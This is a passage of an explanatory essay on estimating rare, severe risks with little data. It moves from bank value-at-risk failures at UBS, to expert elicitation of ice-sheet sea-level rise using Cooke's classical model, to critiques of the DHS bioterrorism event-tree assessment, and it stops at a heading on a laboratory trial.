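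UBS had relied on the same good years. Its VaR and stress tests used five years of "relatively positive growth", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, which describes the bank's own account to its shareholders. UBS had also failed to analyse the risks of the housing market and had relied too heavily on credit ratings, so any error in the ratings carried over into its own assessment of its risk. In its *UBS Subprime Report* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission confirmed the causes that UBS had identified.

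Borrowing made price falls larger. A fund with $1 billion of its own money and $24 billion of loans can hold assets worth 25 times its own money. If those assets lose 2 percent of their value, the fund loses $500 million, half of its own money. It then holds $24.5 billion of assets, 49 times what it has left. To get back to 25 times, it must sell $12 billion of assets. Those sales push prices down further, and other funds with similar assets then have to sell too.

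UBS described this happening in the third quarter of 2007, when investors rapidly reduced their borrowing and left "crowded trades" at the same time. Parts of the market became so illiquid that the bank could not sell its mortgage positions, which proved too large for the market. Price data from calmer times could not have shown what would happen when everyone tried to sell, because few people had needed to sell then.

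Some researchers had warned that VaR itself could cause forced selling. When markets become volatile, each bank's VaR rises towards its limit, and the banks may all sell to bring it down. O'Brien and Szerszen found that banks' VaRs did rise together in the crisis, but the rise took months, and they doubted that such a slow rise could have had the strong effect predicted. Because VaR rose so slowly, it gave little warning and was probably not the main cause of the selling.

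### The case for VaR

VaR was not meant to measure the largest possible loss. If a bank's one-day 99 percent VaR is $23 million, it should expect to lose more than that on about one day in a hundred, but the loss on that day could be $24 million or $2 billion. Critics who compare UBS's losses with its VaR often ignore this. UBS wrote down its subprime investments by $18.7 billion in 2007, more than 20 times the highest ten-day VaR it reported that year, but those losses built up over months.

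This defence doesn't explain UBS's 79 exceptions in two years. VaR is meant to predict how often losses will pass the threshold, and UBS's losses passed it far more often than predicted.

Another defence is that VaR left out many of the positions that lost money, which is partly true of UBS in 2008. On 1 January that year, the bank removed its illiquid American mortgage positions from VaR and put separate limits on them, so VaR no longer covered further losses on those positions. But the 50 exceptions in 2008 came from the positions that remained in VaR. UBS blamed extreme market movements and a breakdown in the usual relationship between its positions and their hedges. In 2007, VaR had still included the mortgage positions, and UBS admitted that its measures had underestimated the potential losses.

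The strongest evidence for VaR is that some banks did much better than others with similar tools. O'Brien and Szerszen studied five banks. At the three with the lowest exception rates in the crisis, VaR rose to more than twice its earlier level and still helped to predict the next day's volatility. At the other two, it stayed in a narrow range while losses continued. Two of the better banks and one of the others used standard historical simulation, so the choice of formula can't explain most of the difference. How banks measured their positions and how quickly they updated their data may have mattered more, but the published figures do not show which.

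Managers also have to act on what they know. UBS's analysts were warning about subprime mortgages in 2007 while its trading teams were asking for higher risk limits.

Backtesting at least exposed the error quickly. For a correct 99 percent VaR, the chance of four or more exceptions in a quarter is less than half a percent, and UBS had 16 in the third quarter of 2007. Its regulator's rules then required it to hold more capital for the same VaR. VaR was defensible in the sense that outsiders could discover it was wrong, although only after the bank had begun to lose money. Nobody could have tested an estimate of a once-in-1,000-years loss in the same way.

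### Expected shortfall

After the crisis, the Basel Committee, the international group of bank supervisors that writes capital standards, decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall in its market risk rules. Expected shortfall at the committee's 97.5 percent threshold is the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days.

A bet with a rare large loss shows the advantage. Suppose a trader earns $100,000 on 99.5 percent of days and loses $50 million on the other 0.5 percent. The bank loses about $150,000 a day on average, but the 99 percent VaR is zero, because the large loss happens on fewer than one day in 100. Among the worst 2.5 percent of days, one in five has the large loss, so expected shortfall is about

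(0.2 × $50 million) − (0.8 × $0.1 million) = $9.9 million.

Replacing VaR at 99 percent with expected shortfall at 97.5 percent makes almost no difference for a normal distribution, where the two measures are 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, expected shortfall is 2.91 standard deviations. The new rules also require banks to calibrate the measure to a period of severe stress and to allow more time for selling illiquid assets.

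Governments have been slow to adopt these rules. In Britain they take effect on 1 January 2027. The part that lets banks use their own models, which is where expected shortfall applies, starts on 1 January 2028 (KPMG, *Basel 3.1*). American regulators published a softer version of their proposal on 19 March 2026 (Global Finance, *Basel III Framework Faces Reworking*). In June 2026, the European Commission said it would wait three more years to see what Britain and the United States did (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, 2026). Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, describes this decision as temporary relief that has done little to encourage European banks to use their own models.

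Expected shortfall still depends on estimates of the tail, and it needs more data than VaR to be equally precise, because a few extreme losses can dominate the average. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated it for their five banks using extreme value theory. Before the crisis, their estimates were reasonably close to the actual average loss beyond the VaR threshold, but during the crisis they were too low. Calibrating to the stress of 2008 helps if the next crisis resembles that one, but it cannot show how prices will move when investors hold different assets or different investors have to sell.

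The new measure also leaves open how much credit a bank should get for spreading its risks. Wilkes (2026) reported in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* that the Commission had still not completed its permanent reforms in December 2026, and that dealers wanted a new correlation parameter that would recognise diversification across asset classes. At the end of 2007, the separate ten-day VaRs for shares, interest rates, currencies and commodities at UBS's investment bank added up to 880 million Swiss francs. The bank subtracted 266 million, or 30 percent, for diversification, although correlations within and between asset classes had broken down over the previous six months.

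## Melting ice sheets: structured expert judgment in place of data

Banks had decades of market prices, even if most came from ordinary days. When glaciologists met in 2018 to estimate how far melting ice sheets could raise the sea, they had about 25 years of satellite measurements, none from a world several degrees warmer. Coastal planners still need an upper figure, because a sea wall built for the middle estimate has an even chance of being too low. A group of researchers therefore asked the glaciologists for probabilities, tested how good each one was at giving them, and weighted their answers by the results. This is a form of structured expert judgment, in which experts give probabilities under a fixed protocol and their answers are scored or combined by rule.

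### Why models and records gave no upper figure

An ice sheet gains mass from snow and loses it when its surface melts and when its glaciers flow into the sea. A glacier's speed depends on the shape and slipperiness of the ground under it, on the floating ice shelves that hold it back and on ocean currents, and scientists cannot observe many of these directly. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) adds that the satellite record is too short to separate the effect of warming from slow natural swings. Of the 22 experts surveyed for the paper, seven thought that recent losses in West Antarctica were largely natural variability, seven gave more weight to outside causes such as warming, and eight gave the two equal weight.

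Models also have to include processes that nobody has seen on a large scale, such as marine ice cliff instability. If a floating shelf breaks up, it can leave a cliff of ice too tall to support its own weight, and when the cliff collapses it may expose a taller one behind it. An early attempt to model this process led to a median forecast of 1.5 metres of total sea-level rise by 2100 under high emissions, compared with 0.7 metres in the previous report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC put the ice sheets' share at between 6 and 35 cm, but this was a "likely" range, which Bamber and colleagues treat as running from the 17th to the 83rd percentile. On that reading there was about one chance in six of a larger contribution, and the IPCC did not say how much larger it might be.

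### What the experts were asked

Bamber and colleagues chose researchers who had published on ice sheets in the previous five years or so. Thirteen attended a two-day workshop in Washington and nine attended one near London. Another nine declined or could not come. The experts discussed the questions as a group and then answered them privately.

They considered three processes (snowfall, surface runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea) for each of three ice sheets: Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They did this for four dates and two scenarios, in which the world is 2 °C or 5 °C warmer in 2100 than before industrialisation. For each of the resulting 72 quantities, an expert gave a median, a value with a 5 percent chance of being too high, and a value with a 5 percent chance of being too low.

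The experts also estimated how likely extreme outcomes were to occur together, such as the chance that Greenland's runoff is above its 95th percentile if its discharge is. That chance is 5 percent if the two are independent, and higher if there is tail dependence, as there was among mortgage losses. For 2300 in the warmer scenario, the 95th percentile of the total for all three ice sheets is 8.2 metres if they are independent and 9.7 metres with the dependence the experts described. Adding the three separate 95th percentiles would give 12.1 metres, which would be right only if the three always reached their extremes together.

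The table gives the combined results, measured from 2000.

| Year | Median at +2 °C | 95th percentile at +2 °C | Median at +5 °C | 95th percentile at +5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 cm | 27 cm | 12 cm | 38 cm |
| 2100 | 26 cm | 81 cm | 51 cm | 178 cm |
| 2200 | 72 cm | 231 cm | 130 cm | 750 cm |
| 2300 | 120 cm | 426 cm | 225 cm | 988 cm |

Sea level also rises because seawater expands as it warms and mountain glaciers melt. With these and other sources included, total rise by 2100 has a median of 69 cm and a 95th percentile of 126 cm in the cooler scenario, and a median of 111 cm and a 95th percentile of 238 cm in the warmer one. The sea therefore has a 5 percent chance of rising more than 238 cm if the warmer scenario occurs. The experts gave no probability for either scenario, so these figures don't give an overall chance of exceeding 238 cm.

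In the highest estimates, most of the sea level rise from ice sheets comes from Antarctica. In the warmer scenario, Greenland supplies about half of the average contribution in 2100. In the worst tenth of outcomes, Greenland supplies 30 percent and West Antarctica, the least understood of the ice sheets, supplies 49 percent.

### Later evidence

No measurement can yet confirm or refute a forecast for 2100, but the forecasts for 2050 are easier to check. Bamber and colleagues took 0.76 mm a year as the ice sheets' contribution to sea level from 2000 to 2010. That rate would add 3.8 cm between 2000 and 2050, so the median forecasts of 10 and 12 cm would require losses to accelerate. Losses have accelerated, but not yet by enough. *Mass Balance of the Greenland and Antarctic Ice Sheets from 1992 to 2020* (Otosaka, Shepherd and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the ice sheets lost 372 billion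 tonnes a year between 2016 and 2020, which raises the sea by about 1 mm a year. The rate from 2020 to 2050 would have to average more than two and a half times that for the total to reach even 10 cm.

Research on ice cliffs has made one route to the highest figures look less likely. *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability during the 21st century* (Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) simulated the Thwaites Glacier after the loss of its ice shelf and found no runaway collapse of its cliffs this century. The glacier could still retreat in other ways. The experts in 2018 had not relied entirely on cliff collapse. Their median for Antarctica lay between the results of a model with cliff collapse and one without it, and closer to the one without.

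In its 2021 report, the IPCC projected a likely total sea-level rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100 under very high emissions. It could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, though it had low confidence in such outcomes, and the 2018 elicitation was one of its sources for them. The elicitation's 95th percentile therefore remains plausible, but no one has an independent way to show that it is the 95th percentile rather than the 85th or the 99th.

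### How Cooke's classical model scores an expert

The ice-sheet study used a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed in the 1980s. He called it the classical model because it treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis to be tested. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane describe it as the best-known method that evaluates experts' performance when combining their answers.

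The analyst first writes seed questions, which are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, but the experts do not. For one seed question in an earlier ice-sheet study, experts estimated the average climatic balance of Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps in 2009/2010, in kilograms per square metre. Experts give their 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles for each seed question, as they do for the questions the study is meant to answer.

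Three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bands. If an expert is well calibrated, 5 percent of true values will fall in the lowest band, 45 percent in each of the middle two and 5 percent in the highest. Let *p*ᵢ be these expected shares and *s*ᵢ the shares that actually fell in each band over *N* questions. The calibration score is

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)),

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. This is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

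An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the information score rewards narrow ones. The analyst takes an interval wide enough to hold every expert's quantiles and the true value. If *r*ᵢ is the share of that interval taken up by band *i*, the information score is

I = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ),

averaged over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, each with an interval from 0 to 100. Anna always gives 25, 50 and 75 as her quantiles, and Ben always gives 40, 50 and 60. The true values are 20, 35, 43, 45, 48, 52, 55, 58, 66 and 71.

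| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bands | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 68% | 32% |

Ben's 90 percent ranges missed the true value four times in ten, when a well-calibrated expert would expect one miss. His narrow ranges partly make up for this by giving him an information score three times Anna's. But the calibration score can fall much faster than the information score can rise. If Ben had missed six times, with three true values above his ranges and three below, his calibration score would have been 0.0018 and his weight less than 1 percent.

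In practice he would then get no weight, because the model excludes experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. The cutoff also removes the incentive to exaggerate, because with it experts maximise their expected weight in the long run only by giving the quantiles they believe.

The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions. Averaging their quantiles is easier but makes the result overconfident. With equal weights, the average of Anna's and Ben's 95th percentiles is 67.5, but the average of their distributions gives an 11 percent chance of a value above 67.5, rather than 5 percent. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that averaging quantiles failed a standard calibration test in 18 of 33 past studies.

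### How the glaciologists scored

The ice-sheet study had 16 seed questions. The analysts left out two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The calibration scores of the other 20 ranged from 0.52 down to 0.000000014, according to Bamber and colleagues. Twelve experts scored below the cutoff of 0.01 and received no weight. Two of the remaining eight together received almost three-fifths of the weight.

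Excluding experts changed the result much more than weighting those who remained. Before adding the baseline rate of loss, the average contribution in 2100 in the warmer scenario was 86 cm when all 20 experts counted equally, 63 cm when only the eight best-calibrated counted equally, and 59 cm when those eight were given Cooke's weights. Counting all 20 equally would have produced a figure almost 50% higher than the published one.

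The two workshops broadly agreed, with 95th percentiles for the same date and scenario of 166 cm in Washington and 198 cm in London. This is some evidence that a different group of glaciologists would have given a similar answer, although glaciologists read the same papers and can share the same mistakes.

### Tests against equal weighting

The simplest alternative is to give every expert the same weight. Colson and Cooke compared this with weighting experts by performance in 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015, on subjects from food safety to invasive fish. Performance weighting had the better combined score in 32. But the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours performance weighting.

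A fairer test would compare the forecasts with what happened, but researchers rarely observe the quantities they ask experts about. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this strong would happen about 0.1 percent of the time. The performance-weighted combination typically scored 1.4 times as high as the equally weighted one, down from 3.4 times when the same questions were used to both set and test the weights.

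On new questions, the weighted combination was about twice as informative as the equally weighted one but somewhat less well calibrated. That is a good trade for someone who wants a useful range for an ordinary quantity, but a worse one for a planner who has to guard against the upper tail, because a range that is too narrow will leave out the outcomes the planner most needs to know about.

Earlier tests had been less favourable. Robert Clemen removed seed questions one at a time and found that performance weights won in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two other researchers found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Cooke argues that removing single questions is biased against his method. Suppose that one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads, another gives it 20 percent, and the coin has landed heads and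 tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50 percent. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's. The combined forecast rises to 68 percent heads and does badly on the omitted tail.

The coin example shows that the bias is real, and splitting the questions into larger groups reduces it. But Cooke devised the model and co-wrote both the ice-sheet study and the model's main validation, so tests by researchers with no stake in it would be stronger evidence. In an earlier ice-sheet elicitation, one of the 33 studies, performance weights did slightly worse than equal weights on held-out questions, with a ratio of 0.88.

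### From seed questions to the real question

Even a perfect result in these tests would show only that skill on some seed questions carries over to others. A question about Iceland's glaciers in 2009 tests whether experts know the field and recognise the limits of their knowledge, but not whether anyone can judge how West Antarctica will behave at temperatures no scientist has observed there. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* points out that it is difficult to calibrate experts on phenomena that nobody has seen and few understand. It also cites an argument that expert knowledge of sea-level rise fits too many probability distributions to justify choosing one.

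Past ice-sheet elicitations give the objection some support. A panel in 2012 gave a 95th percentile of 84 cm by 2100 for warming of about 3.5 °C. In 2018 the comparable figures were 73 cm for 2 °C and 170 cm for 5 °C, which interpolates to about 120 cm for 3.5 °C. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough. Bamber and colleagues call this widening "negative learning" and attribute it to a better understanding of how complex the ice sheets are. If they are right, the 2012 panel's range was probably too narrow, and its seed questions did not reveal this.

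A defender of the method can reply that the alternative is worse, because planners will use some upper figure anyway, and without seed questions they would have no reason to prefer a careful expert to a confident one. Bamber and colleagues note that the method identifies people who can quantify their uncertainty, and that these are not always the people with the highest reputations. They do not present the method as a substitute for research into the ice.

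The ice-sheet estimate meets much of the standard for defensibility. The experts' answers are public, so anyone can change the weights and recalculate, and a second panel reached a similar figure. Ice follows known physical laws and does not react to forecasts as an adversary might, and satellites can observe the smaller losses that would come before a rapid collapse. The 95th percentile is still hard to defend, because if seas rise by less than that by 2100, critics will not be able to tell whether the experts gave extreme rises too much probability or the world was lucky.

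### Delphi and IDEA

Cooke's model scores experts and combines their answers, but does not specify how much they should talk to one another. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously and never meet. Over several rounds, a coordinator sends them a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and they may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior figure to dominate, but experts may move towards the group's median simply because it is the median, so agreement at the end does not show that the answer is right.

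The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private answers but adds a discussion. Each expert first gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within that range. The experts then see one another's answers, discuss why they differ, and each make a second private estimate. The analyst combines these second estimates. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings rather than to produce agreement, and it might have helped the two glaciologists who misread their questions.

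An analyst can combine IDEA with elements of Cooke's model by adding seed questions and weighting the experts' second estimates by performance. Without seed questions, IDEA improves the experts' discussion but provides no evidence about which of them are well calibrated. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use IDEA to estimate the steps in AI risk scenarios, including attacks on computer systems, because data on harm from AI are scarce. They do not claim that their approach works for diffuse risks such as disruption of the labour market.

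### Which experts to trust with a number

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed for years about expert intuition. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly, while Kahneman had studied confident professionals whose predictions were poor. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust when similar signs are regularly followed by similar outcomes and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A nurse who has cared for hundreds of premature babies may recognise an infection before a blood test confirms it, because the signs recur and the test soon shows whether she was right. Someone who predicts politics decades ahead has neither regular signs nor prompt feedback. People feel equally sure in both situations, so their confidence doesn't show whether their intuition is reliable.

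Kahneman and Klein also warned that professionals can be expert at some parts of their work and not others. An auditor may be excellent at checking accounts but poor at detecting fraud, and may not notice moving from one task to the other. Similarly, glaciologists can learn to predict how much snow a glacier will gain next winter because they see the result every spring, but they will never get feedback on a forecast for 2300. Their knowledge of physics still makes them better judges of such a forecast than a random member of the public, but they have to apply it through reasoning that others can examine, because they have had no chance to develop an intuition for the answer.

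This suggests asking, before accepting any expert's probability, how many forecasts of this kind the person has made and how soon they learned the results. A weather forecaster has made thousands with known results. A nuclear engineer can draw on many pump failures but few core meltdowns, and someone estimating the chance of human extinction from AI has no past results to draw on.

### Near-term AI progress as a source of seed questions

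Many short-term questions about AI have clear answers. An analyst can ask a panel what score the best model will reach on a named benchmark in six months, how much a company will spend on computing, or how many incidents a public database will record. The panel could answer 15 of these questions in an afternoon, and within a year the analyst would have calibration scores for every member.

Results so far suggest that experts have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts gave a median forecast of 14 percent for the score on one coding benchmark, and a model has since reached 33 percent. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6 percent chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025.

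The same tournament included superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests. Their selection was much like an extreme form of Cooke's weighting. Colson and Cooke note that the project that first identified superforecasters in effect gave zero weight to 98 percent of its participants. The superforecasters put the chance of the Olympiad result at 2.3 percent, lower than the AI experts did. They had shown their skill mainly on questions about current events, and it did not carry over to this question, even though it was also a short-term forecast.

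One true value above an expert's median is weak evidence of poor calibration, because half of a calibrated expert's true values should fall there. The 33 percent score counts heavily against an expert only if it is above that expert's 95th percentile. More questions of the same kind may add less evidence than they seem to, because Cooke's calibration test treats seed questions as independent, but one unexpected advance can raise the scores on ten benchmarks at once. If all ten always moved together, every score would be above a perfectly calibrated expert's 95th percentile one time in 20. The expert would then get a calibration score below one in a trillion and be excluded. An analyst should therefore mix questions about benchmarks with questions about unrelated matters such as prices, laws and accidents.

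A good score would still be weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate the risk of a catastrophe. A forecaster might accurately predict what next year's models can do without knowing how many people would use them to cause harm, whether defenders would respond in time, or how governments would behave in a crisis. Someone who underestimated AI progress may not have underestimated the danger, since better AI may also improve defences. Scoring 5th and 95th percentile estimates on 15 questions also doesn't test how well a forecaster judges much rarer events, because checking one-in-1,000 estimates takes thousands of forecasts.

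Seed questions are more useful when the analyst has already split a catastrophe into steps. If one step is that a model can complete a specified task by a certain date, short-term forecasts of similar abilities are a fair test of the experts estimating that step, and their scores can set the weight each expert's estimate receives. Estimating the chance that someone then uses the model to kill thousands of people requires different experts and different seed questions, and suitable questions may not exist.

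## Biological attack: an adversary who chooses, and AI assistance

Predictions can change what terrorists do, though they don't affect how fast an ice sheet melts. A terrorist who learns that the authorities expect an attack on one city can choose another. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimated the risk of biological terrorism with a method that engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. Critics objected mainly that terrorists, unlike reactor parts, choose what to do.

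### An event tree for attackers

In 2004, President George W. Bush ordered an assessment of biological threats every two years, to guide spending on defence against them. The first covered 28 disease-causing agents and ranked them by expected deaths. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to appoint a committee to review the method. The committee reported in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* (2008) that DHS credited the approach to reactor studies, including NUREG-1150.

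The event tree had 17 stages. The first was how often terrorists would begin an attack, followed by their choice of target and agent and the later steps of the attack, including several points at which the authorities might stop it. Experts estimated how likely each outcome was, given some of the earlier ones. Suppose they gave a group a 20 percent chance of choosing one target, a 10 percent chance of then choosing one agent, and a 5 percent chance of then carrying out the attack. This path would have a one in 1,000 chance, so if the attack would kill 10,000 people, the path would add 10 expected deaths for each attack that a group begins. The largest tree for a single agent had 192,928 such paths.

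DHS then reported each agent's share of the expected deaths from all 28 agents, but not the total. If there were only two agents, they would score 0.25 and 0.75 whether their expected deaths were 10 and 30 or 10,000 and 30,000. Readers could see which agents ranked higher, but not whether any of them justified spending. The committee also could not check the results, so the assessment failed the first test of a defensible estimate.

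### Why an attacker's choice is not a chance event

The National Academies committee reported mathematical errors and needless complexity, but correcting the arithmetic would not have resolved its main objection, which was that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". Terrorists can see some of a country's defences and look for weak points, so their choice of target depends on how well the government has defended each one. The same problem arises after an attack. DHS had allowed for groups that strike more than once, but the committee believed a first attack would change every assumption in the tree.

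Suppose that an attack would kill 1,000 people in the northern of two cities and 800 in the southern one. Experts think there is an 80 percent chance that terrorists will choose the north. The government has enough money to prevent 900 deaths and can divide it between the cities as it likes. If the probabilities are fixed, it should spend everything in the north. An attack there would then kill 100 people, and the expected number of deaths would be

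(0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 800) = 240.

But terrorists who see the defences and want to kill as many people as possible will attack the south, where 800 will die. The government would do better to spend enough to prevent 550 deaths in the north and 350 in the south, because an attack on either city would then kill 450.

| Defence | Expected deaths if the probabilities stay fixed | Deaths if attackers see the defences |
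|---|---|---|
| None | 960 | 1,000 |
| Everything in the north | 240 | 800 |
| Divided between the cities | 450 | 450 |

The 80 percent may have been a good estimate of what the terrorists would have done before the government spent the money, but it was a bad guide to spending it, because the terrorists could change their plans in response.

Parnell, Borio and three colleagues, all of whom had served on the committee, also made a weaker argument in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). They argued that experts assessing the attacks of 11 September 2001 in advance would have multiplied a small probability that the attackers would choose the World Trade Center by a small probability that they would use planes, making the danger look insignificant. But a small probability for one detailed path is not a mistake, because a thousand such paths, each with a one in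 10,000 chance, add up to 10 percent.

### The case for asking experts

DHS (2008) rejected the main objection, saying that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had first discussed terrorists' aims and decisions, so their estimates already allowed for an intelligent adversary. According to DHS, one committee member had agreed at a meeting that this was possible. DHS also said that only one of the supposed mathematical errors was real, and that it had not affected the results. A simpler analysis that DHS ran alongside the event tree had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of its priorities.

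DHS had requested a technical note from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. They later developed the defence with others, including Steven Bennett, who had managed the assessment. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* that every probability, whether of a terrorist attack, a storm or a machine failure, depends on what the analyst currently knows. They recommended estimating risk by multiplying the chance of an attack by its chance of success and by the harm it would do.

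Nothing in probability theory rules this out. A football fan can estimate the chance that a penalty taker will shoot to the left, even though the player is trying to outguess the goalkeeper. But an expert's estimate of what terrorists will do holds only for the defences the expert had in mind. A government that wants to compare ten defence plans needs ten sets of probabilities, each assuming that the terrorists have seen that plan. Using one set for all ten would repeat the mistake in the two-city example.

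### What the attacker knows

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) sided with the committee, of which Gerald Brown had been a member. They describe an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks by likelihood and always picks the third. The two attacks the defender thinks most likely then have no chance of happening. Another attacker, unsure what will work, picks whichever attack the defender ranks first, so a random ranking would be as accurate as an expert one.

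Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. Plan B looks like the attacker's better choice, so a conventional analysis would put all the defences there.

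Now suppose that the attacker can discover in advance whether plan B will work. There is a 40 percent chance that he finds it won't and tries plan A instead. Defending only against B saves an expected

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives,

while dividing the defences saves

(0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000.

If the attacker can't learn anything useful, he will always choose B, and defending only against B is best after all. The probability that he chooses A is therefore either 0 or 40 percent, depending on research that the defender may know nothing about. If the attacker can investigate both plans, and prefers A when both will work, the probability is 30 percent. There is then also a 28 percent chance that neither plan will work, in which case he may not attack at all.

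Even a long record of attacks could mislead. Brown and Cox invented one in which 46 percent of type A attacks had succeeded and only 11 percent of type B. A defender would naturally strengthen the defences against type A. But skilled attackers had carried out most of the type A attacks and hardly any of the type B ones:

| | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
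| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with type B. If stronger defences against type A push both groups towards type B, each group's success rate will roughly double. The defender had accurate frequencies but did not know who had chosen which attack, or why.

Ezell responded that Brown and Cox had "repackaged" limitations that he and his colleagues had already described. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that he had not answered any of their examples. Both sides seem to have accepted the limitations but disagreed about whether experts can allow for them in a single number. Brown and Cox's examples suggest that experts can't when the attacker knows more than they do.

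### Models in which the attacker chooses

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) proposes three alternatives in which the analyst specifies what the attackers want and then calculates what they would do. The easiest to adopt is a decision tree. The analyst keeps the probabilities for chance events but has the attackers take the option with the greatest expected damage at each of their decisions. DHS could have built it from the existing event tree with ordinary software.

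In the second alternative, the government makes investments too large to hide, the attackers see them and choose, and the government then responds with whatever it has in place. The divided defence in the two-city example is a small version of this calculation, without the government's response.

The third uses game theory, which studies choices that depend on what others choose. Suppose the government can fully protect only one of the two cities, and can hide which one. Let *g* be the chance that it protects the north and *q* the chance that the attackers choose the north. The attackers have no reason to prefer either city when

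(1 − *g*) × 1,000 = *g* × 800, so *g* = 5/9,

and the government has no reason to prefer protecting either one when

*q* × 1,000 = (1 − *q*) × 800, so *q* = 4/9.

The government protects the north more often, so the attackers choose it less often, even though an attack there would do more harm. An expert who looked only at the possible death tolls would probably have predicted the opposite. Analysts rarely know the death tolls this precisely, so the committee's version solves the game many times with randomly drawn figures and counts how often each choice is best.

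DHS objected that this assumes attackers know which choices will do the most damage. Even after a decade of modelling, the US government could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack, and terrorists would know less. The models would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, which nobody has. The committee's partial answer was that attackers who want something other than maximum deaths will do less harm than the model predicts. In the two-city example, no choice of target can kill more than 450 people if the government divides its defences. But a government that always plans for the most capable attacker may spend heavily on defending against attacks that no real group could carry out.

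A more recent method, adversarial risk analysis, combines game theory with experts' probability estimates. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* explains that the method does not assume both sides have the same knowledge. The analyst assigns probabilities to what the attackers might want and believe, then works out their best choice in each case. This answers DHS's objection but reintroduces expert judgement at an earlier step. Brown and Cox recommended listing every set of probabilities that fits the evidence, instead of relying on one, and choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad.

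None of these methods shows how often anyone will attack. The committee recommended removing that stage from the tree. It thought the most useful measure for comparing biological, chemical and radioactive threats was the harm an attack would do if it happened, along with the attack's likelihood when possible. An estimate conditional on an attack is easier to defend because it does not require predicting whether a terrorist will decide to act.

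### A short record with few successes

Any estimate of how often biological attacks happen has to be based on very few cases. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant food and made 751 people ill, but nobody died. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times in the early 1990s to cause mass deaths with biological agents and failed. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001.

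So few past attempts give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If an analyst counted ten attempts and decided that two had succeeded, the 95 percent interval for the success rate would run from about 2.5 to 56 percent. The count is also doubtful, because it may omit groups that failed in secret, and whether an attack that makes hundreds of people ill counts as a success depends on the definition used.

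Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks at least sets an upper bound on the risk. No biological attack has killed 100,000 people in the past 50 years, so by the rule of three the yearly chance was probably below 6 percent. Estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred can still fall below that bound. The bound is also based on a period when almost no attacker could have had help from a capable AI model.

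### A laboratory trial with novices

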